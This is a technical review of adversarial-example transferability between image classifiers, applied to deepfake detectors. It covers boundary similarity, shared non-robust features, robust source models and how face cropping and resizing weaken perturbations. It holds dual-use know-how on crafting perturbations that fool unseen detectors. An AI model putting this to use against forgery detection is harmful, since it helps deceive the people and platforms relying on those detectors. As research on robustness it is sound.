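For a pair of neural networks, the average distance to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of length 1.96, only about 20% longer than the one needed to fool the source, would therefore typically cross both boundaries. The attack used a length of 5, more than twice that. Even 1.96 is large by the standards of deepfake studies, equivalent to changing each pixel by 0.07, or about 18/255.

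With an adversarially trained target, the gap grew to 0.63 and the total rose to 2.27. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training left the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly made the gradient less useful to an attacker.

That conclusion doesn't hold for adversarial training in general. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Paiton and colleagues, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, but the adversarially trained network kept 65% accuracy even when perturbed in the direction of its own nearest boundary. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. Both effects were much larger than the differences between architectures, so two networks with the same architecture can have quite different boundaries if they are trained differently.

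### Large image networks

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, using 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. But when each image was moved a long way along one network's gradient, each of the other networks misclassified between 75% and 93% of the resulting images.

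Part of the explanation is that these cosines, though small, were about 4 to 15 times what chance would produce. The networks usually receive about 150,000 values per image, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026.

The perturbations were also very large, typically changing brightness by about 23 of the 255 steps. Random noise of that size caused errors too, but the networks still classified 67% to 86% of the noisy images correctly. When Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples with changes of only 1.2 to 1.6 steps, at most 16% of them fooled another network.

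To see why the larger perturbations transferred, they plotted the five networks' decision boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish. The plot showed a plane through the space of possible images, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The regions where each network gave the right label had closely matching outlines. All five were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction, so a large step along that gradient moved the image outside all of them.

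VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. An image changed slightly so that it falls inside this hole would fool VGG-16 but not the other networks. Holes like this may help explain why small perturbations transferred so poorly.

This is direct evidence of similar boundaries in large networks, but it comes from one slice around one photograph, and Liu and colleagues judged the match by eye. A single distance can also be misleading when a boundary is this complicated. Along VGG-16's gradient from another image, ResNet-152's classification changed from right to wrong and back several times, and Tramèr and colleagues' measure would record only the first crossing.

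### Why a chosen wrong label rarely transfers

The attacks described so far aim for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made on a single network almost always produced the chosen label on that network, but only 0% to 4% of the time on another network.

The slices help explain this. The region for the correct label ended in fairly similar places across the networks, but the labels beyond it varied more. Just outside that region, all three ResNets gave the label "orange" along VGG-16's gradient. Further away, even the ResNets gave different labels. Each slice also contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 available labels, so it had no targeted examples for most labels.

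Even when the attack didn't target a particular label, the networks gave the same wrong label more often than expected by chance. This happened for 13% to 40% of the adversarial examples made on VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair, although there were 999 possible wrong labels.

Targeted attacks transferred better when Liu and colleagues made each example using four networks at once. The fifth, left-out network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of these examples. In a slice for one such attack, the left-out network also had a region with the chosen label in the same place as the other four, but it was much smaller.

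This problem largely disappears for a detector whose only labels are "real" and "fake", because a fake image that crosses the boundary can only be labeled "real". The low transfer rates for chosen labels on ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to transfer between deepfake detectors.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares newer ImageNet classifiers, using a measure that records where a model is sensitive but not how strongly. A model's sensitivity map has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which is +1 if the gradient is clearly positive, −1 if it is clearly negative and 0 if it is close to zero. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps (+1, −1, 0, 0) and (+1, 0, 0, −1) have a similarity of 0.5, because each has two nonzero entries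 and they match on one.

The researchers tested four ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones. The similarity was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed. The adversarially trained classifiers' sensitive pixels were concentrated on the main object in the picture, while those of ordinary classifiers were scattered.

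Transfer rates followed a similar pattern, although they were low for both groups. With a standard attack and a budget of 4/255, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time on average, compared with an average of 5.8% between adversarially trained classifiers. The 5.8% is notable because adversarially trained classifiers are hard to fool even with a white-box attack, which succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Transferred attacks succeeded at between a tenth and a third of the white-box rate, depending on the pair. With a budget of 16/255, the averages were 6.2% for the ordinary classifiers and 37.2% for the adversarially trained ones.

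A shared architecture did not help transfer much. At 4/255, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

However, adversarial examples can also transfer between models with dissimilar sensitivity maps. At 16/255, the same standard attack on Swin-B, an adversarially trained classifier, fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, although the two groups' maps had almost nothing in common. The paper warns that high rates at this budget may reflect general damage to the image. But at the same budget, the ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations fooled other ordinary classifiers only 6.2% of the time, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. Like the gradient formula, the maps describe only the model's response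 at the unaltered image.

The study also tested purifiers, which filter or regenerate an image to remove perturbations before it reaches a classifier. A separate map, based on each purifier's response to random noise, showed positive similarity for every pair. Attacks made through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255 against eight others and an unprotected classifier. All these systems contained the same ResNet-50, so this result mainly measures whether a perturbation survives different preprocessing. Success still depended on which purifier was used to make the attack. Attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, a purifier that uses an image-generating model.

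### What a shared boundary can mean

Adversarial examples often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Similar boundaries alone don't explain this difference, because they should make transfer work about equally well both ways. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, found that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 transferred much less well to VGG-16.

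This asymmetry makes sense if the distance between the models' boundaries depends on direction. Suppose an attack on model A follows a direction in which A's boundary is 2 units from the image and B's is 2.2 units away. An attack on B follows a different direction, in which B's boundary is 1 unit away and A's is 6 units away. With a perturbation of length 3, the attack on A also fools B, but the attack on B doesn't fool A.

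Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer should be considered one example at a time. An adversarial example fools the target model only if the target's decision boundary separates it from the original image. The average similarity between two models' boundaries therefore isn't enough to determine whether a particular example will transfer. Because this condition is true by definition, it doesn't explain why the two boundaries would be in similar places.

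To test how much transfer varies, researchers trained one source network and 100 target networks on the same digit images. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers made 100 adversarial examples very close to the source network's decision boundary and recorded the share of targets each one fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image, but was 0.18 across all the examples. Whether an attack transferred therefore depended much more on the original image than on the particular perturbation.

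Two models can therefore share a boundary near one image and along some directions but differ elsewhere. For an adversarial example to transfer between two deepfake detectors, their boundaries only need to be close in the direction of the attack and near enough to the image for the perturbation to cross both.

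## Experiments on the features that models share

Separately trained models may have nearby decision boundaries because they learned the same non-robust features from the data. A perturbation that reverses one of these features would then fool every model that relies on it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed this explanation and tested it by training networks on images that appear to have the wrong labels.

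### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. If the two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, then y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the right class for an image x.

- *Useful feature:* the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least some positive number ρ.
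- *Robust feature:* the average is still at least some positive number γ after an attacker has altered every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.
- *Useful, non-robust feature:* the average is positive on unaltered images but negative under attack.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for each of two features. If an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 on each image for the first feature, the average falls no further than 0.4, so that feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8 on each image for the second, the average falls to −0.3, and that feature now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favor the robust feature.

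### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features by building a training set in which the perturbations were the main clue to each image's label.

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object.
2. They gave every training image a new label. In one version the label was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog".
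3. They perturbed each image until the network gave it the new label. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing each colour value by about 2/255.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels. To a person, this training set looks mislabelled, with ordinary pictures of cats marked "deer".
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

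They also ran the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

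Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more impressive result because the visible content of the images in that version is misleading. A network that learned what cats look like from this training set would label every cat in the test set "deer", the next label on the list, and score close to zero. The new network gave the next label for only 16.2% of test images, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects.

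A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which such small changes seldom fool. A new network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next label for 65.5%. Without useful features in the perturbations, it learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment and obtained correct labels for 62.0% of test images after training with random labels and 33.4% after training with the next label.

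Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data by rebuilding each image to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Under perturbations of length 0.25, an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images was 48.2% accurate, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals. This worked only against weak attacks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on rebuilt images was 42.2% accurate at a budget of 3/255 but 2.0% accurate at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. They found that the network trained on rebuilt images had gone back to using non-robust features, which those images still contained.

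### From shared features to transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, models trained on separate samples of it should learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this explains the overlap Tramèr and colleagues found between the adversarial directions of different models.

To test the link with transfer, they trained five network architectures on CIFAR-10 images that had been perturbed using the ResNet-50 and given the next label on the list. An architecture that scores well after this training must be good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same five architectures on ordinary data and attacked them with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. The architectures that had learned more from the mislabelled images were fooled more often. The pattern also held when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

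This is the most direct evidence that shared features cause transfer, but it is a correlation across five architectures and one source model. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might score high on both measures.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. He then tested these examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with them. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

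| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source gave the attacker's chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gave the attacker's chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the examples gave the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the examples gave the next label on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the source model almost every time, but they rarely transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Like the XOR dataset, they show that a model can be fragile in ways that other models for the same task are not.

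The column for the ordinary attack also slightly weakens the original result. The network trained on those examples followed the visible objects more often than the perturbations (40.4% against 23.7%), whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse. When Nakkiran limited the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change per pixel, the network followed the perturbations slightly more often than the objects (33.2% against 27.3%). Networks therefore learn from the perturbations, but whether they follow them more often than the visible objects depends on the attack.

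Nakkiran also built a dataset in which non-robust features could not cause adversarial vulnerability. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training early, the network was robust.

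Nakkiran also objects that, under the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues, every dataset has useful, non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by showing that it has them. For any robust feature, one can write down a second function that has the same values on all natural images but changes abruptly when those images are altered slightly, and this function counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but argue that their experiment shows more than the definition requires. If the attack had only disturbed abrupt, artificial functions of this kind, the new network would have learned nothing that worked on unaltered images.

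The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing other flaws in a model would not make it robust. They also argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones a new network learned nothing from. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. The reply is fair, because Nakkiran had to design an attack specifically to avoid transfer, and the ordinary attack at the same budget transferred about half the time.

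### Leaked features and copied models

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for another way that a network could learn from mislabelled images. Suppose that a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless for predicting the label, because half the cats are labelled "dog". But an attack that pushes each image towards its new label might raise the feature by 0.1 for every image labelled "cat" and lower it by 0.1 for every image labelled "dog". The robust feature would then be weakly linked to the new labels, and a network could learn this link and apply it to unaltered images.

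To estimate the size of this effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to be robust. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the unaltered test images. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for this dataset. Guessing would give 10%, so leaked features account for about 13 of the network's 53 percentage points above chance, or a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might explain more.

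When each image was given the next label on the list, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Robust features in this version strongly indicate the old class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. Goh therefore considers the 43.7% result sound and the 63.3% result doubtful. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had designed the version with fixed labels partly to rule out leakage.

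Eric Wallace, another participant in the discussion, proposed that the new network was copying the old one through its labels, which networks can do even when the images are unperturbed and the labels are wrong. For example, if an imperfect network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a second network can learn from this mistake to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is often correct. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new networks often had a different architecture, so they could not have copied the old one's weights. They could only have copied its features, and this would not help on unaltered images unless the features were useful. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about terminology.

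### Models trained without labels

The experiments above all used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. They used three methods: matching two altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise from an image. For each method, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features to measure how useful those features were for recognising objects.

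Researchers used a supervised network to make one training set of mainly robust features and another of mainly non-robust ones. For each set, they divided the accuracy of networks trained on it by the accuracy of networks trained on natural images, and took the lowest ratio across four kinds of learning. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Non-robust features that work well in supervised learning are therefore much less useful to a network that learns in another way.

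Likewise, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures, but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when both were ResNet-50s. How a network was trained affected transfer more than its architecture did. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning, not real properties of the images.

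These results narrow the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues but do not overturn it. Adversarial examples could still transfer between supervised networks because those networks share non-robust features, even if networks trained differently do not use them. However, training two models on the same images is not enough to make them share these features. The training methods must also favor the same patterns in those images.

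### Robust models as sources

If transfer depends on shared features, an attacker should prefer a source model whose features many other models use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slightly robust networks have such features. They made adversarial examples on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained against perturbations of different lengths. With the attack's perturbations limited to 16/255, they measured how often other ImageNet classifiers gave the wrong label chosen by the attacker.

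| Target | Ordinary source | Source trained at length 0.1 | Source trained at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Xception and EfficientNet are common backbones for deepfake detectors, although these versions were trained to recognise objects. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, and CLIP learned to match images with written descriptions. Spread evenly over an image of this size, a change of length 0.1 alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Training the source against changes this small still raised the success rate on every target. For the convolutional networks, the first three in the table, success then fell as the source became more robust.

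Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to the features that each source network uses. An ordinary network relies on many fragile features, only some of which other networks share, so an attack can fool it by changing features that the target doesn't use. A slightly robust network no longer uses the most fragile features, so an attack has to change ones that other networks also use. A very robust network no longer uses most non-robust features, including those that ordinary targets depend on, so an attack on it doesn't change them.

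They tested this explanation by altering one image until the source's last internal layer gave the same response to it as to a different image. If the source and target share features, the target's last internal layer should also respond similarly to the two images. For Xception, the cosine between the two responses was 0.462 with an ordinary source, 0.594 with a source trained at length 0.1 and 0.404 with one trained at length 5. For ViT, the corresponding values were 0.066, 0.206 and 0.086. Feature overlap therefore peaked at about the same robustness as transfer.

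The low values for ordinary sources fit poorly with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks may share only a few features, some of them especially easy to attack. The CLIP results also qualify the findings of Li and colleagues, because a suitable source can produce a fair amount of transfer to a network that learned in a different way.

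In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested robust sources across a wider range of architectures. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then chose four small ones as sources and eight large ones as targets, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs attacked with a budget of 16/255. Lower accuracy means that more attacks transferred.

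| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained sources had an advantage of only about 6 percentage points against ordinary targets, but 35 points against adversarially trained targets. The adversarially trained networks in the collection classified only about 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly, but their lower accuracy can't explain the 35-point advantage, because both kinds of source were tested against the same targets.

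The advantage against ordinary targets may be small because the training was too strong. Awad and colleagues trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, which can add up to a length of about 3. Springer and colleagues found that transfer to convolutional networks was best when they trained against changes of length 0.1, and clearly worse by length 1. The two studies used different attacks, so this comparison is rough.

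Awad and colleagues think that adversarially trained networks attend to the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an animal's head and legs, while ordinary networks attend to scattered textures. Their evidence is a few heat maps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that a standard attack transferred between adversarially trained classifiers about as well as one designed for transfer. This suggests that the attacks transferred mainly because the models were similar.

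Adversarial examples can also transfer well between ordinary networks that resemble each other. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer from a small ordinary DenseNet, EfficientNet or ViT to a larger one of the same family. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on such a match, so a robust source is attractive.

### Separating shared features from quirks of one model

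Both kinds of adversarial example exist. To study how common each one is, Crawford and colleagues sorted examples by their effect on four copies of the attacked network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They measured how far the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. If the score is near 0, the example exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

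The share of bugs fell steeply as the budget grew. The table counts successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Bugs, ordinary ResNet-50 | Bugs, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Perturbations just large enough to fool the source model transfer poorly, partly because they often exploit a quirk of that model. Larger perturbations can change features that other networks also use.

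Using transfer to identify shared features and then using shared features to explain transfer is somewhat circular, so Crawford and colleagues looked for other differences between examples that transfer and examples that don't. They made non-transferring examples with Nakkiran's method and trained a network on them. It scored only 7.8% with the next label on the list, and 11.3% with random labels. The researchers also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training the attacked network to both kinds of example. The attacked network still gave ordinary adversarial examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave the non-transferring ones that label 3.9% of the time and the correct label 85.7% of the time.

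The four copies had the same architecture and training data as the attacked network, so this is an easy test of transfer. If the figures for ordinary networks also hold for face images, very few adversarial examples at the usual deepfake budget of 8/255 would exploit quirks of a single network. Failures to transfer between detectors would then have another cause, such as different features or preprocessing.

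### Classifiers with hand-designed features

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to classifiers that do not learn their features from pixels. These classifiers used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a method that divides an image into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each. One might expect this coarse summary to discard a faint perturbation.

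Hsain and colleagues made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images on a VGG16 network and tested them on four traditional classifiers that used HOG features. At a budget of 4/255, a one-step attack reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network, by 14.4%. The one-step attack did more damage than a ten-step attack in all 32 comparisons. They suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of VGG16 that HOG discards, while a single step disturbs the image's edges.

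This result may mean that some transfer comes from basic patterns, such as edges, that almost any image classifier uses. But the researchers measured accuracy on the training images, so the perturbations may only have made memorised images harder to recognise. One classifier scored 74.3% on the training images but only 33.4% on images held out during tuning, so much of its accuracy came from memorisation. The researchers also used only one source model, did not repeat any runs and did not compare the perturbations with random noise of the same size.

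### The prediction for deepfake detectors

The classifiers in these experiments generally learned the same classes from the same collection of images. Deepfake detectors share the labels "real" and "fake", but the meaning of "fake" depends on the forgeries in the training data. A detector trained on face swaps might learn to detect traces of the join between the new face and the rest of the picture. A fully synthetic face has no such join, so a detector trained on synthetic faces would need other cues, perhaps in the texture of the skin. A perturbation that hides the join could fool the first detector without changing the cues the second one uses.

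If shared features cause transfer, adversarial examples should transfer less between detectors trained on different forgery methods than between detectors trained on the same ones, even when the detectors have the same backbone. Li and colleagues' results suggest a similar effect for detectors whose backbones were trained in different ways, such as one built on CLIP and another on a supervised network.

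The difference may be smaller than this reasoning implies, because both detectors also learn from real faces. If they rely on the same signs that a face is real, an attack that adds those signs to a fake could fool both. Measuring the effect requires detectors that differ in training data but not in preprocessing. Mamede and colleagues met this condition in a controlled comparison of sixty detectors.

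## How face cropping, resizing and augmentation change a perturbation

Detectors with the same neural network can respond differently to an adversarial video if they crop and resize the face differently. Research comparisons often standardise only part of this preprocessing. In *TwinD* (2026), for example, every detector received the same face crops but resized and normalised them in its own way.

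### The gradient of a whole detector

A detector can be written as f(P(x)), where x is the original frame, P crops and resizes it, and f is the network. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini use this notation for image classifiers in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022) and point out that the common resizing methods are linear, meaning that each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Cropping is also linear once the face box is fixed, so P(x) = Mx, where the matrix M holds the weight of every input pixel in every output pixel.

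If the matrix M crops and resizes a frame x before the network f receives it, then by the chain rule the detector's input gradient is Mᵀ∇f(Mx). Multiplying by Mᵀ distributes each entry of the network's gradient at the small image over the frame's pixels, in proportion to their weights in M. Pixels outside the crop have zero weight, so their gradient is zero.

If two detectors have the same network f but a different M, their gradients generally differ. In an extreme case, both detectors halve the width of a row of pixels, but detector A keeps the odd-numbered pixels and detector B keeps the even-numbered ones. A's gradient is zero at every pixel that B keeps, so the cosine between the two gradients is 0. A perturbation along A's gradient therefore does not change the input to B's network.

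Resizing software often averages neighbouring pixels instead of discarding some of them, and this can also erase a perturbation. Suppose the attacker changes a row of pixels by +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε. Averaging the pixels in pairs cancels these changes. The coarser pattern +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε survives if the pairs line up with it. But if the crop starts one pixel further along, every pair contains one +ε and one −ε, so this pattern also cancels.

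Some detectors avoid resizing because it blurs fine detail. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) compared resizing with cropping in six detectors of AI-generated images. Cropping generally gave better results for this reason, mainly on real images. Because of the blurring, a fine perturbation could reach the network in a detector that crops but not in one that resizes.

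### Face boxes of different sizes

A difference in crop size usually weakens a perturbation without erasing it. Suppose one face detector draws a box 300 pixels wide, another draws a box 330 pixels wide around the same centre, and both crops are resized to 256 pixels. An attacker working with the smaller box adds a wave that repeats 64 times across it and continues at the same spacing beyond its edges. The larger box contains 64 × 330/300 = 70.4 repeats, which also span 256 pixels after resizing.

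Even if the two versions of the wave are in phase at the centre of the crop, they move out of phase towards the edges. If one completes Δ more cycles than the other across the crop, their correlation is about sin(πΔ)/(πΔ).

| Cycles in the smaller box | Cycles in the larger box | Δ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 17.6 | 1.6 | −0.19 |
| 64 | 70.4 | 6.4 | 0.05 |

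For a linear classifier whose weights follow the original wave, the correlation is the share of the attack's effect that remains. That share is about three-quarters for a broad pattern and nearly zero for a fine one.

The table shows the loss for a classifier that depends on exact pixel positions. A convolutional network would probably lose less, because it applies small filters all over the image. The finest wave in the table changes only from 4 pixels per cycle to about 3.6, and many small filters would hardly distinguish the two. The face also shrinks by the same proportion as the perturbation, so a network that was insensitive to scale would not be affected.

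The size of the crop also determines which evidence the network receives. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) describes a detector for images already cropped to the region around a face. With a tighter crop, the detector scored 56.05%, about 34 percentage points lower than on the full images. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of the band around the face, where a swapped face joins its surroundings. The comparison was not fully controlled and involved no attack. But if a source model crops this tightly, its gradient in that band is zero, so a perturbation computed with that model leaves the band unchanged, even if the target model relies on it.

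### Small shifts of the crop

If two face boxes are the same size but one is a few pixels further left, the face and the perturbation shift together within the crop, because both are part of the frame. Whether this shift matters depends on the network.

A layer is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. A classifier built only from such layers, with a final step that averages over all positions, would give the same output for a shifted image, apart from effects at the edges of the crop. Convolution is shift-equivariant, but most convolutional networks also shrink the image as they process it, by keeping values only at fixed points on a grid. If a network keeps the first value in each pair, the row 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, but the same pattern shifted by one pixel becomes 0, 0.

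*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) identifies this downsampling as a main reason real networks respond to shifts. It cites a finding from *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that shifting an image by one pixel can change a classifier's output with 30% probability. Augmentation during training did not prevent this.

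*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposed blurring the values before downsampling, so that each retained value also reflects its neighbours. This helps, but in tests of networks that used blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time when the image was a different size from the training images. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) found that the non-linear layers contribute to the problem too, and introduced a network that is also unaffected by shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Face crops often produce such shifts. For example, when a 300-pixel box is resized to 256 pixels, moving the box by one pixel shifts the network's input by about 0.85 of a pixel.

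These experiments used ordinary images, which are probably less sensitive to a shift than an adversarial example that has barely crossed the decision boundary.

### Normalisation and augmentation

Normalisation has much less effect on a perturbation than resizing or cropping, although Neekhara and colleagues group the three together. Normalisation subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another constant. If a detector divides every channel by 0.5, the perturbation doubles in size, but so does the contrast of the face. It does not move or mix pixels, and the gradient keeps its sign at every pixel. Dividing the channels by different constants can change the angle between two detectors' gradients, but only slightly if the constants are similar.

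Augmentation changes f but leaves P unchanged. If a developer blurs half the training images, fine patterns are missing from half the examples, so the network has to rely more on coarser patterns. The detector should then be less sensitive to fine perturbations when it is the target of an attack. Its gradients should also be coarser, so an attacker who uses it as the source model should get coarser perturbations, which are more likely to survive another detector's cropping and resizing.

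Adversarial training, which can be seen as an extreme form of augmentation, reduces the share of fine detail in a network's gradients. Jiang and Chen measured this share on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.55 and an adversarially trained one scored 0.31. They did not test ordinary blurring or compression, which may change the gradients less.

### Experiments that change only the preprocessing

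The clearest test of face crops comes from face recognition. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the same recognition network and changed only the face detector that runs before it. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system uses the cosine between two lists to decide whether the photographs show the same person. The attacks altered photographs of 300 people so that the system would no longer recognise them.

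The table shows results for one of the three attacks. The similarity is the cosine between the original photograph and the altered one, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Face detector used in the attack | Face detector in the target system | Similarity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 0.56 | 96% |
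| MTCNN | OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| OpenCV | MTCNN | 0.35 | 94% |
| Centerface | OpenCV | 0.71 | 22% |

Up to 78% of the attacks failed against the same network when only the face crop differed. All three attacks still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when the face detector was switched among MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace, which draw similar boxes.

The success rates exaggerate some of the differences between face detectors. The attack made with MTCNN changed the similarity more in the OpenCV system than in the Dlib system, but succeeded less often in the OpenCV system. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, and the OpenCV system evidently accepts a match at a lower similarity. The similarity scores are better evidence of the crop's effect, and they show that attacks lost much of their strength even in some cases where they nearly always succeeded.

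The overlap between the boxes explained little of this loss, only about 15% of the variation for attacks made with Centerface. Two crops can overlap by the same amount but differ in scale or position, and the network may respond differently to each.

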